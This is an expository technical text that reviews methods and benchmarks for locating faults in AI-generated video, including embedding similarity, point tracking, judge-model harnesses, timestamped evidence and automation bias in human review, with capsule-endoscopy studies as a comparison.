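To match objects by appearance, a network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar pictures. Some networks specialise in faces, while others, such as DINOv2, handle objects in general. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

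Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the stored kettle has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1. In warmer light, the same kettle gives (0.7, 0.6, 0.4), which has length 1.005. The similarity is (0.56 + 0.36 + 0) / 1.005, or 0.92. The table adds three other things the camera might show at 1:05, with invented embeddings, and gives the results for three thresholds.

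| On the counter at 1:05 | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kettle, warmer light | (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.92 | Match | Match | Match |
| Similar but different kettle | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.85 | Match | Match | Flag |
| Same kettle, handle turned away | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.75 | Match | Flag | Flag |
| A vase | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.27 | Match | Flag | Flag |

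At RoboProbe's threshold of 0.25, even the vase would pass. That threshold is reasonable for linking masks a few frames apart, after another model has removed the unlikely candidates, but it can't establish that an object is the same one after 21 seconds. A threshold of 0.90 catches the swapped kettle but also flags the original when its handle is turned away. No threshold gets all four right, because the swapped kettle looks more like the stored picture than the original does from behind.

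Storing several views helps because, if the camera saw the back of the kettle during the pouring, the software can compare the turned kettle with that view instead. Developers also have to set the threshold using labelled examples from similar footage, since a similarity of 0.8 can mean different things for different networks.

Software can also miss a slowly changing face if it only compares frames that are close together. Suppose the face's embedding turns by one degree each second, always in the same direction. Faces one second apart have a similarity of 0.9998, which no sensible threshold would flag. After 40 seconds, the similarity to the first face is 0.77. The software therefore has to compare late faces with a fixed early one.

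### Scoring motion from point tracks

Point tracks can reveal bad motion even if nobody has labeled the objects. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAJAN, a network that compresses the paths of many tracked points into a short summary, then uses it to predict the paths of other points in the same video. TRAJAN was trained on real motion, so its predictions should be more accurate for realistic movement than for strange movement.

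The score counts how many reconstructed points land close enough to the tracked ones:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of points the network places within a chosen distance of their true positions. A visible point placed farther away counts as both a false positive (FP) and a false negative (FN). If 80 of 100 visible points are close enough, J is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. The final score averages J over several distances.

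Allen and colleagues compared TRAJAN with human ratings on two collections of generated videos, with three raters per video.

| What people rated | Correlation, EvalCrafter videos | Correlation, VideoPhy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of motion | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Consistency of appearance | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Realism | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Interactions between objects | 0.19 | 0.09 |

These correlations are too weak for deciding whether a particular video is faulty, although the raters disagreed a good deal with each other, which limits how closely any score could match their ratings. TRAJAN's average scores for 11 whole generators matched people's ratings of realism much more closely, with a correlation of 0.9.

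TRAJAN may be more useful to a reviewer for showing where to look in a video. It can score each point over a short stretch of time, and in one example the low scores fall on a glove as it changes shape. Allen and colleagues give examples of this but don't measure how often the low scores fall in the right place.

In another of their videos, a beer glass collapses smoothly into a table. People rated it poorly, but TRAJAN gave it a high score because the motion was smooth and easy to track. TRAJAN would probably fail to flag the tea that rises in the cup for the same reason.

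*MotionInsight* gives the tracks to a VLM instead of turning them directly into a score. SAM 3 finds the chosen object, CoTracker3 follows points on it, and another program estimates the camera's path so that the VLM can separate the object's movement from the camera's. The VLM's scores for object consistency had a correlation of 0.761 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.370 for GPT-5.4 and 0.732 for a volunteer who hadn't taken part in the annotation. The VLM had an advantage over the volunteer because it had been trained on the same annotators' ratings.

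The improvement came from the tracks, not from using more frames. Without tracks, the correlation was 0.510 when the model was trained on 16 frames and 0.406 when it was trained on 64. Drawing the object's path on the frames didn't help either (0.475). The model's developers warn that the method is less suited to fluids, smoke and fire, because these have no clear outline to follow.

### People across cuts

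Cuts interrupt every track at once, so a check on a film's characters has to compare separate shots. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 sequences averaging 5.3 shots. Its software finds each recurring character, follows them within a shot and compares their embeddings across shots. For qualities that embeddings don't capture well, small VLMs trained on the output of a much larger one score whether objects keep their state (a full glass shouldn't be empty after the cut), whether people and objects stay in consistent places, and whether their relative sizes make sense.

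Ten experts rated 25 of the generated sequences, with four experts per sequence. Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.78 overall and 0.75 for physical continuity. When two sequences differed in their human ratings for physical continuity, the automatic score put them in the same order 75.2% of the time. With only 25 sequences, the true correlation for physical continuity could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

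The experts checked 12 of the benchmark's 16 measures, but not identity consistency. The good overall agreement is therefore no evidence that the embedding score correctly measures whether a character stays the same person. In one example, the generator LongLive turns a middle-aged man into a young boy partway through a sequence, while HoloCine keeps him the same. Yet their identity scores over the whole benchmark differ by only 0.05, at 0.532 for LongLive and 0.582 for HoloCine. LongLive may do better on other sequences, but the score may also drop too little when a character becomes a different person.

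Wang and colleagues also report that average visual scores fall from 0.78 within shots to 0.58 across them, which they describe as a 25.6% drop. The first score measures picture quality and the second measures identity similarity, so the percentage doesn't mean much.

Which generator leads is also uncertain. Among systems that receive one prompt for a whole story, Seedance ranks first in the main results, but LTX-2 ranks first in a second table that uses 100 sequences per system.

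### Looking for the least expected moment

A tracking check requires specifying which object to follow. A prediction-error check can flag anything on screen without this, but a large error doesn't show which object is wrong or what is wrong with it. Unusual but physically possible events can also cause large errors.

*PhysTrace* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes the prediction in words. It cuts a video into two-second windows that start one second apart. For each window, a VLM describes what the footage shows and uses notes on earlier windows to describe what it should show. A second model turns the expected description and the actual footage into embeddings. Their cosine similarity is the window's score, so the window with the lowest score is the least expected.

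The VLM adds to its notes only when something new appears or changes. For the tea video, the notes from before 0:44 might include a kettle on the counter. The expected description for 1:05 would then mention the kettle and fit the bare counter poorly. The slowly changing face would be much harder to catch, because the same description could fit both the early and late faces.

To test whether the method finds the right moment, Yoo and colleagues added violation times to IntPhys 2, which has pairs of possible and impossible videos but no times. They discarded seven pairs whose two videos were identical, then compared each of the remaining 499 impossible videos with its possible version and marked when the violation happened. They released these times as IntPhys2-Timing. A method scores a hit if the one-second interval it chooses overlaps the marked period.

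| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| PhysTrace with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.4% |
| PhysTrace with Qwen3.8-27B | 73.1% |
| PhysTrace with GPT-5.4 | 70.3% |
| Prediction error, V-JEPA 2 (two versions) | 44.9% and 61.1% |
| VLM that scores each window, with earlier context | 60.4% |
| VLM that scores each window alone | 38.9% |

These figures cover only eight of the benchmark's 16 categories. Yoo and colleagues left out those with ambiguous object identities, heavy occlusion, clutter or unusual structures, because these made it hard to evaluate timing reliably. Judging from the published percentages, 283 videos remained. This excludes many of the scenes in which a person would most want help. Even in the easier scenes that remained, the best version found 94.7% of the objects whose properties changed but only 68.4% of the permanence violations.

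Some hits also come from luck. The videos last about 10.6 seconds, so if a violation lasts two seconds, an interval chosen at random would overlap it about 31% of the time. PhysTrace does much better than that, but a two-minute video has far more places where it could wrongly locate a violation.

A larger problem for practical use is that every video has a lowest-scoring window, even a video with no faults. The hit rate covers only videos already known to be impossible. Yoo and colleagues suggest treating a video as fault-free if its lowest score is above 0.16, but they don't test this threshold. When they compare the videos in each pair, the impossible one has the lower minimum 67.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the notes on earlier windows, the figure is 50.4%, so almost all of the method's ability to tell the two videos apart comes from those notes.

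The same Qwen model was right 53.5% of the time when asked directly whether a video was possible. PhysTrace has an advantage in this comparison because it compares two videos, while the direct question covers one at a time.

The method may also miss small differences in appearance. When Yoo and colleagues changed one detail in captions of real videos, such as the subject or a colour, 84.9% of the changes lowered the similarity score, and the rest left it unchanged or raised it. A sentence that mentions "a kettle" would still fit if a different kettle replaced the first.

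### When the tracker is wrong

Tracking software can lose an object that is still in the scene. *Learning Long-term Motion Embeddings for Efficient Kinematics Generation* (2026) notes that when CoTracker3 is used on generated videos, points can lose their match over time, leaving incomplete or inconsistent tracks. Hands make this problem worse by covering objects. In the RoboProbe videos that Yang and colleagues checked for deformed objects, the robot's hand covered at least half of the object at some point in 30% of cases.

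RoboProbe's persistence check flagged 12.3% of real robot recordings, in which presumably nothing vanished or multiplied. Gemini alone flagged 0.8%. If 50 of 1,000 videos had a real fault and the check caught all 50, it would also flag about 117 of the other 950 at this rate, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct. Running a new search on the frames where the track broke could remove some false flags before a person reviews them.

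Twins and identical objects cause tracking software to swap identities rather than lose track. Suppose two identical mugs pass behind a box, and both have a similarity of 0.98 to the stored mug when they come out. RoboProbe's formula then adds 0.015 to the cost of either match for appearance, so the choice depends on distance. If the right mug has travelled a distance of 0.4 and the wrong one is 0.1 away, their costs are 0.115 and 0.04, so the software picks the wrong one. It may then report an identity change that never happened or miss a real one.

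Even the best trackers make more of these mistakes than people do. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that its model scored 79.3 and 81.5 for keeping the same label on the same object in footage from smart glasses, while people scored 87.9 and 89.4. *TOC-Bench* (2026), which uses SAM 3's tracks to write questions about objects, lowers a track's confidence score when it detects a possible swap and leaves out identity questions about unreliable tracks. A checking tool could likewise mark such a track as uncertain instead of raising an ordinary flag.

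When someone changes clothes, whether the software identifies them as the same person depends on which part of the image it compares. Comparing whole-body embeddings may make someone in a new coat register as a new person, while comparing face embeddings still matches them. A coat that turns from red to green in the middle of a shot is a violation, but a change of coat is normal if the story has moved on to the next day.

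Cuts can also look like faults. If every object in the room seems to vanish in the same frame, the software has probably missed a cut. Even when the software marks the cut correctly, a kettle's absence from a close-up of the cup isn't evidence of a fault, because the counter it sits on is out of frame.

A tracker can correctly detect that an object is missing but wrongly flag this as an error when someone may have carried the object off unseen. In the tea video, the kettle is missing at 1:05 and nobody could have taken it. But if a second person had been in the kitchen at 0:44 and was gone by 1:05, a viewer could reasonably assume that they had taken it. The software can report who was out of sight and for how long, but whether that is enough to explain the disappearance is a judgement about the scene.

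A kettle replaced by a similar one is the reverse case, since nothing seems to be missing. *GeCo* (2025) tests 30 clips in which a hidden area reappears with a different object in it. A check based on motion between frames failed almost completely, because no motion connects the old object to the new one. Comparing the scene's depth before and after the area was hidden located the change effectively. If the new kettle had the same shape as the old one, depth wouldn't help much, and the check would depend on the similarity threshold again.

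### Flags that a person has to settle

Software can close some of these flags by looking again, and others need someone who understands the scene and has read the prompt.

| Flag | Software can close it if | A person has to settle it if |
|---|---|---|
| Object lost while in view | A fresh search finds it in the missing frames | The search fails, but something may be covering it |
| Object missing after an absence | It is visible elsewhere and the video shows the move | Someone could have moved it out of sight |
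| Object looks different | Another stored view matches closely | The similarity is near the threshold |
| Possible swap | A visible mark tells the two apart | They look alike and crossed out of sight |
| New clothes or hair | The prompt asks for the change | The prompt doesn't mention it |

The footage the reviewer needs also depends on the type of flag. For a suspected replacement, two enlarged stills of the kettle side by side are probably enough. For a missing kettle, two stills confirm that it has gone, but the reviewer has to watch the 21 seconds between them to check whether someone took it.

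## Pointing people to the right seconds

A flag on the tea video saves little time if the reviewer still has to search two minutes of footage for the fault. *Timestamped evidence* is a claimed fault with its start and end times, a description and sometimes a region of the frame. Judge models also produce scores, verdicts and explanations, but these take longer to check than timestamped evidence.

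| Output | Example | What a person has to do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Physics: 2 out of 5 | Watch the whole video and score it again |
| Verdict | Physically implausible | Watch until a fault turns up, or to the end |
| After-the-fact explanation | Some objects interact unrealistically | Work out which objects, and when |
| Timestamped evidence | 0:14.0 to 0:16.5, lower centre: the spoon passes through the side of the cup | Replay 2.5 seconds |

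When a model justifies a score or verdict it has already given, its explanation may not describe how the model reached it. A model can also use faulty reasoning to arrive at timestamped evidence, but this matters less because the reviewer can check the claim against the footage.

The claim has to be specific for that to work. A reviewer can check whether the spoon passes through the china in those 2.5 seconds by replaying them at half speed, which takes five seconds. "The spoon moves strangely" is too vague to check because it could describe almost any stirring. Marking a region helps most when the fault is away from the main action, where the reviewer wouldn't otherwise look.

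For the missing kettle and the changing face, the evidence also has to include the time of an earlier frame for comparison.

### How Spotlight tests models

*SPOTLIGHT* (Chinchure, Ravi et al., 2025) tested whether VLMs can produce this kind of evidence. The researchers made 600 videos, averaging 6.5 seconds, from 200 prompts using three generators (Veo 3, Seedance and LTX-2). Paid annotators marked when each fault started and ended, described it, assigned it one of six types and rated how noticeable it was. After a first round, the researchers kept only the annotators who had found at least three faults per video and written at least eight words about each. Those annotators then annotated all 600 videos again.

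After merging duplicates, the researchers were left with 1,604 faults, which lasted 2.49 seconds on average. Other people checked 100 of these and rated 93% of the descriptions and 99% of the time spans at least somewhat correct. The way the researchers selected annotators probably made the list more complete, but it may also have encouraged annotators to look for a third fault where only two were worth reporting. In the final list, 484 videos have three or more faults.

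To decide whether a model has found a fault, Spotlight compares both the times and the descriptions. For the times, it uses

time precision = (overlap between flag and fault) / (length of flag)

This differs from the precision of a set of flags. GPT-4o-mini rates the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 10, and the benchmark divides the rating by 10. A flag matches a fault only if both numbers are at least 0.7. Each flag can match only one fault, and software chooses the pairing with the highest total score.

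The table shows the share of listed faults that people and models matched, first under this rule and then with only one of its two conditions.

| | Time and description | Description only | Time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human annotators | 26.8% | 34.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked about each fault type separately | 13.3% | 30.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% | 26.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked once | 8.0% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

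The better models do nearly as well as people on either condition alone, but match only about half as many faults when a flag has to meet both. Matching the time alone is fairly easy because the average video has 2.7 faults, each lasting more than a third of the video, so a flag can land on one by chance.

The human figure of 26.8% measures how much a new annotator's list of faults overlaps with one that several people had built up over two rounds. New annotators checked 80 of the videos for this comparison. Chinchure and colleagues point out that different people notice different faults and that few will write out a long list, so the figure doesn't mean that people miss three quarters of the faults. The low overlap also suggests that some of the models' unmatched flags are real faults that nobody had listed.

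People had the most trouble with things that appear or disappear. They matched 12.1% of these faults, compared with 33.9% of the physics faults. Gemini matched 9.0% and 14.4%, respectively. The kettle would therefore be harder to catch than the spoon, even in clips this short.

Qwen3-VL often marked the whole clip as faulty. For an average fault (2.49 seconds) in an average video (6.5 seconds), marking the whole clip gives a time precision of 0.38, so the flag fails. Reka's PhysicalRealismBench suggests a possible cause, since models in its tests seemed to skip some frames and may not have seen when a fault began.

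### Why a useful flag can fail

Suppose a judge model flags the spoon from 0:13.5 to 0:17.5. The fault lasts from 0:14.0 to 0:16.5, so the flag covers all of it and has a *time recall* of 1. But only 2.5 of the flag's 4 seconds show the fault, so its time precision is 0.625 and it fails Spotlight's test however good the description is. A reviewer would still find this flag very helpful, because the extra half second at the start shows the spoon inside the cup, which makes it easier to see the spoon pass through the side.

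| Flag on the spoon | Time precision | Time recall | Reaches 0.7? | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:13.5 to 0:17.5 | 0.625 | 1 | No | Shows the whole passage |
| 0:15.0 to 0:15.2 | 1 | 0.08 | Yes | Shows five frames from the middle |
| 0:00 to 2:00 | 0.02 | 1 | No | Saves no time |

Chinchure and colleagues had a good reason to use time precision, because a model that flags the entire clip gets perfect time recall. But the threshold is a proportion, so it allows very little other footage around a short fault. A flag that covers a half-second fault can include only 0.2 seconds of other footage, while one that covers 40 seconds of drift can include 17. For reviewers, it would make more sense to allow the same margin around every fault, perhaps a second on each side.

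### Newer models and too many flags

In *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos*, Yadav, Kurian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Spotlight's videos, but with a looser matching rule. A flag passes if its time and description scores average at least 0.7. If they measure time as Spotlight does, the four-second spoon flag passes with a description score of 0.8. A perfectly timed flag passes with a description score of only 0.4, though a description that poor might refer to a different fault.

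Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 29.4% of the faults under this rule on 80 of the clips, so this result can't be compared with the 12.6% and 26.8% above.

| Model | Listed faults found | Flags that match | Flags per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 12.5% | 5.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 32.8% | 15.7% | 5.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 38.1% | 13.5% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, asked once | 17.1% | 13.5% | 3.0 |
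| Qwen3.5-9B, best harness | 50.4% | 29.8% | 4.5 |

GLM 5.3 Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash find more of the listed faults than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about six in seven of their flags don't match any listed fault. Yadav and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

The last row shows that how people use a model can matter more than which model they choose. A *harness* is the program around a VLM that selects which frames to show it, which questions to ask and which answers to keep. Yadav and colleagues left the VLM unchanged and had a language model write and revise many harnesses, using annotated clips to see which worked best.

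One of the harnesses scans the clip in 2.5-second windows, checks the whole clip against its prompt, and uses motion and object software to find other suspicious moments. It then rechecks the eight shortest candidates at eight frames per second, trims each to at most 0.6 seconds, and keeps the best three as flags. The short limit probably helps because a brief flag inside a longer fault gets perfect time precision. A tool for reviewers should also play some footage before and after each flag.

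Spotlight's original score ignores false flags. When Yadav and colleagues searched for harnesses that did well on it, they got one that produced about 1,350 flags per clip. It matched 84.0% of the listed faults, but only 0.2% of its flags were correct.

All of Spotlight's clips are generated, so Yadav and colleagues also tested the models on 400 real ones. With fixed prompts, models wrongly flagged between 72% and 100% of these clips, and the harnesses developed on Spotlight were no better. After the researchers added real clips to the search, the rate fell to 7.5%, and the harnesses still found 49.2% of the impossible events in Bai and colleagues' videos. False flags matter more in long videos, where most segments may be fine. For every 20 segments without a fault, a reviewer would have to check one or two at a false-flag rate of 7.5%, but practically all of them at 99%.

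### Systems that give times, regions and reasons

Some detectors of AI-generated video give timestamped evidence for their classifications. A studio already knows that its own video is generated, but it could use the evidence to find what needs repair.

In *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), 25 annotators watched generated clips next to real ones with similar content. They marked each fault's type, time span and position, then the corresponding normal region in the real clip. This helped them tell generation faults from damage caused by video compression. The resulting model, Skyra, gives a type, a time span and a box for each fault it reports.

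In *DAVID-XR1*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model that gives a fault type, a time, a point in the picture and a reason. In both projects, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the human annotations and had it write step-by-step reasoning that led to them. They then trained their models on that reasoning, so the models learned to imitate explanations written by a model that already had the answer. A convincing account from either trained model of how it inspected the video is therefore weak evidence that it looked at the right place.

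Skyra's later training also rewarded correct verdicts and up to three pieces of evidence in the right format, but didn't check whether the evidence was true. Li and colleagues warn that its explanations may be partly hallucinated. Skyra was built for five-second clips and receives 16 frames from each, about one every 0.3 seconds. In the two-minute tea video, 16 frames would be 7.5 seconds apart, and there would be only a one-in-three chance that any of them showed the spoon in the china.

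The model in *Verus-Insight* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first lists what to check in a particular video, such as whether a spoon stays inside a cup. It then reports what it finds for each item, with a time and region where possible, before giving a verdict. The training lists include some items with nothing wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to report a fault for every item. The final stage of training rewards the model for finding the faults that people had reported, which Skyra's training doesn't do.

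Zhang and colleagues compared several models on Verus-Bench, their own collection of real and generated videos with human annotations.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Reported faults that match | Listed faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-Insight | 89.1% | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.0% | 25.7% | 29.9% |
| Skyra | 69.3% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The first column averages accuracy on real and generated videos. Verus-Insight gets almost nine in ten verdicts right but finds only 15% of the listed faults, so an accurate verdict is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. The two general-purpose models find about twice as many. On another collection, RewardData, Verus-Insight finds 37.4% of the listed faults, compared with about 55% for each of the general-purpose models. But 33.7% of the faults it reports match the list, about twice Gemini's share,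 perhaps because Verus-Insight was trained on other videos from that collection.

Writing out a list of checks improved the model's evidence but not its verdicts. Without the list, its combined score for finding faults (F1) fell from 16.0% to 13.8%, while verdict accuracy rose slightly, to 90.6%. Even when the list covered a real fault, Verus-Insight reported it only 54.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues match faults by meaning, so these results don't show whether the times are right. A model can also reach the right verdict but give the wrong time, as Gemini did with the melting ice in *Physion-Eval*.

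DAVID-XR1's evidence was judged differently from evidence on Verus-Bench, so its much higher accuracy isn't directly comparable. Ding and colleagues had a person check each claim against the footage, so a claim could count as valid even if nobody had listed that fault before. On Verus-Bench, the same claim would count as wrong. Checking the footage is fairer to the models, but it takes more work and doesn't reveal faults that every model missed. On 90 test videos, 54.7% of DAVID-XR1's claims were valid according to the results table, although the text of the paper gives 62.5%. GPT-4.1 was less precise, at 41.2%, but it found 43.1% of the valid evidence produced by all the tested models combined, compared with 29.6% for DAVID-XR1.

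Marking a region can be useful even without a written reason. BrokenVideos, a 2025 dataset, marks where distortions and implausible movements appear in generated videos, which could help train software to outline the cup. An older approach changes the picture. In *Deepfake Caricatures* (2022), Fosco, Josephs and colleagues trained a model on people's responses to deepfakes and used it to exaggerate the distortions in a video, which helped people detect more of the deepfakes. Exaggeration might make a wobbling spoon easier to notice, but it can't help with a missing kettle. It could also make a harmless flicker look like a fault, so a reviewer should always see the unaltered segment before deciding.

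### Retrieving segments from very long recordings

A reviewer who doubts a timestamp in a two-minute video can watch all of it. That isn't possible with 100 hours of footage, so software has to choose which segments to show. In *segment retrieval*, the software divides the footage into short segments, computes an embedding for each and ranks them by similarity to a question.

In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) tested how well judge models can check answers about very long video. They used recorded YouTube videos, about 100 hours for each of seven subjects. A model wrote questions that require evidence from two separate parts of the footage. For each question, it wrote a reference answer, then made four worse versions by changing visual details, such as colours or gestures, that a transcript wouldn't reveal. A judge model sees two of the five answers and has to pick the better one.

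100 hours of footage makes 12,000 pieces of 30 seconds each. The software sends the judge model two frames from each of the 64 best matches. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 75.4% of the time with these frames and 71.0% of the time with frames spaced evenly over all the footage. Guessing would give 50%. The best retrieval model ranked both of the segments needed to answer a question, each 10 to 30 minutes long, in its top ten for only 37.9% of the questions.

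Islam and Song examined 100 comparisons that the strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61%, the retrieval software hadn't found the decisive evidence. In another 15%, it had found the right 30 seconds, but neither of the two frames taken from it showed the decisive moment. The judges received the evidence but misread or misjudged it in only about 22%. This kind of sampling would often miss brief faults, since two frames from a 30-second piece would have about a one-in-six chance of showing the spoon in the china.

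For generated video, retrieval should work best when a person already has something to check. A search for "kettle on the counter" could bring up the counter before 0:44 and at 1:05 so they can compare the two. Retrieval is less useful for finding unexpected faults, because they don't know what to search for. A search for "a person stirring tea" would probably match the segment with the faulty spoon about as well as a correct one.

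### What the PlaylistEval raters could not see

Islam and Song also asked people to judge 152 of the pairs, with three raters for each. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.781, and 93.0% of the ratings favoured the answer that was meant to be better. But the raters watched 30-second clips chosen by another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, instead of searching the footage themselves or watching the two long segments behind each question.

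The model received the question, the reference answer and both segments, and had to find the moments that supported each sentence of that answer. This was a sensible way to save time, and the clips would often show the details that the worse answers had changed. But the model didn't look for evidence for the other answers. If a later scene contradicted the reference answer, the raters would probably never have seen it. High agreement shows that the raters interpreted the same clips in the same way, but not whether the clips were a fair selection.

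Qwen-3.7-Plus had also helped build the benchmark. It checked that the footage supported each reference answer, and each set of worse answers had to pass its ranking test. If it made an error about a scene at that stage, it could repeat the error when choosing clips for the raters.

The clips also make the gap between people and judge models hard to interpret. The raters' 93.0% is well above Gemini's 75.4%, but Gemini depended on a search through 100 hours of footage, while the raters were shown the relevant moments. A smaller model, Qwen-3.7-Flash, improved from 67.5% to 73.6% when the search covered only the two correct segments, about an hour of footage. A fair comparison would give people and models the same clips.

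The same method could hide a fault in the tea video. If the reference answer said that the kettle stays on the counter, a model searching for supporting clips would choose ones from before 0:44. All three raters would see the kettle and agree that the answer was right. They would be more likely to see the empty counter if the software also searched for clips that contradict the answer and added a few at random.

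## What happens when reviewers check only flagged segments

The PlaylistEval raters could judge only the clips that a model had chosen for them. A reviewer with a list of flags can end up doing much the same, even when the whole video is available. Suppose a judge model correctly flags the spoon, the kettle and the changing face in the tea video, but also flags a harmless curl of steam and a reflection. A careful reviewer can replay all five segments, discard the two false flags and finish without seeing the tea rise at 0:40, which the model did not flag.

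*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and overlook what it leaves out. It can lead to several mistakes in video review. One of them, missing problems in unflagged segments, can also happen without bias when the rule is to watch only flagged segments.

| What goes wrong | Example | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts a false flag | A harmless reflection goes into the report as a fault | Have other people judge the segment without the flag |
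| The reviewer misses an unflagged fault | The reviewer watches everything but doesn't notice the rising tea | Compare with people who watched without flags |
| The reviewer anchors on a proposed boundary | The flag on the spoon starts a second early, and the reviewer leaves it there | Give different reviewers different start times |
| A rule limits viewing to the flags | The reviewer never plays 0:40 | Have someone watch the rest |

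A studio may adopt the flags-only rule to save time. Training reviewers to be more sceptical won't help them find the rising tea if they never watch the segment it appears in.

When most flags are false, accepting even a few of the false ones can make a reviewer's report noticeably less accurate. If 30 of 100 flags are correct, and a reviewer confirms 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the others, the report will list about 28 real faults and 7 false ones, so about a fifth of the listed faults will be false.

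### The share of faults found

Let r be the share of real faults that the judge model flags (its recall), c the chance that the reviewer confirms a flagged fault, and u the chance that the reviewer notices an unflagged one. Out of 100 faults, the model flags 100r, and the reviewer confirms 100rc of them. The other 100(1 − r) faults have no flag, and the reviewer notices 100(1 − r)u of those. So

share found = r × c + (1 − r) × u

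Under a flags-only rule, u is zero and the second term disappears. The table assumes that c is 0.95.

| What the reviewer watches | r = 0.6 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 57% | 38% |
| Whole video, u = 0.5 | 77% | 68% |
| Whole video, u = 0.2 | 65% | 50% |

Suppose the same reviewer would find 50% of the faults without any flags. Checking only the flagged segments then finds more faults if r is 0.6, but fewer if r is 0.4. The break-even recall is 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. If r is 0.4 and u is 0.2, a reviewer who watches the whole video and checks every flag still finds only 50% of the faults.

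The best harness that Yadav and colleagues tested found 50.4% of the listed faults in clips averaging 6.5 seconds. At that recall, a reviewer who checked only flagged segments would find about 48% of the faults.

A low value of u doesn't prove automation bias, because the faults that a model misses may also be hard for people to notice. Few viewers would notice the rising tea with or without flags. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to compare how often people notice the faults that the model missed with and without the model's flags on screen.

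### Doctors who view only selected images

Some of the best evidence on reviewing only flagged segments comes from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that films the small bowel. One recording lasts about eight hours and contains around 50,000 images (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026, *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*). A doctor searches it for lesions that may appear in only a few images, which is similar to searching a long video for brief faults.

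Spada and colleagues ran a trial at 14 European centres with 133 patients who had suspected bleeding. Doctors first read each capsule endoscopy video in full, and a second, blinded reading used images selected by software. Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, report that the average reading time fell from 33.7 minutes to 3.8. The assisted readings found relevant lesions in 73.7% of patients, compared with 62.4% for the full readings. Full readings missed 35.2% of lesions and assisted readings missed 12.1%, according to Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*.

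So people can find more when they review less material. If doctors found 87.9% of the lesions from selected images alone, the formula implies that the software's selection included at least 87.9% of them. That is far more than the share of faults that any of Yadav and colleagues' harnesses found in generated video.

Weaker software produced the opposite result. Al-Juhani and colleagues describe an earlier trial at 10 French centres, in which a rapid viewing mode cut reading time from 39.7 to 19.7 minutes but lowered sensitivity by 11.1 percentage points. In another study, doctors who viewed the 100 images that software ranked highest found more active bleeding but fewer ulcers. Video reviewers who rely on a judge model could similarly report more spoons passing through cups but fewer liquids changing volume, and an overall recall figure would not show this difference.

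*Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. The software selected 32% of the images from 20 videos, and these covered 702 of 860 known lesions, so r was 81.6%. Four experts and four trainees each reviewed the selected images.

| | Found by full reading | Found from selected images | Implied c |
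|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 34.3% | 73.0% | 89% |
| Trainees | 24.7% | 53.1% | 65% |

The last column divides the share found by 81.6%. Trainees failed to report about a third of the lesions the software had shown them, so a c of 0.95 may be too high for inexperienced reviewers.

The reported improvement over full reading is probably too large, because the two tasks differed. In the full reading, participants saved one representative image for each lesion. In the assisted reading, they moved every image they considered significant into a folder, and a lesion counted as found if any reported image came within ten seconds of it. Saving more images therefore made a match more likely.

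Park and colleagues' software had also performed better on test images from the collection used to develop it than on new videos. It recognised 96.8% of the test images with significant findings. A studio that relies on a judge model's published recall could likewise find that the model misses more in the studio's own videos. The time saved also varied greatly between videos. In one case of bleeding, the software selected 96.4% of the images, which left reviewers almost nothing to skip.

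Mushtaq and colleagues tested a different system on 242 patients. The average reading time fell from 38.1 minutes to 18.3, and readers had about a sixth as many images to review. The paper gives a sensitivity of 95.3% with assistance and 96.5% without, but it also reports that assisted readings missed 4.7% of patients with a diagnostic finding and standard readings missed 14.8%. The figures for standard readings conflict. They would be consistent if the paper had swapped the sensitivity and specificity of standard reading (it gives the specificity as 85.3%), so the comparison of sensitivities is best ignored.

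### Flags on a video that the reader watches in full

It seems safer to show the flags on the complete video and let people look for anything else. Miyazono and colleagues did this with 249 recordings and two experienced doctors. SEE-AI, their detection software, drew boxes around possible lesions. Each doctor read about half of the recordings with boxes and the other half without, so every recording was read once with boxes and once without. The doctors had to review the entire video either way.

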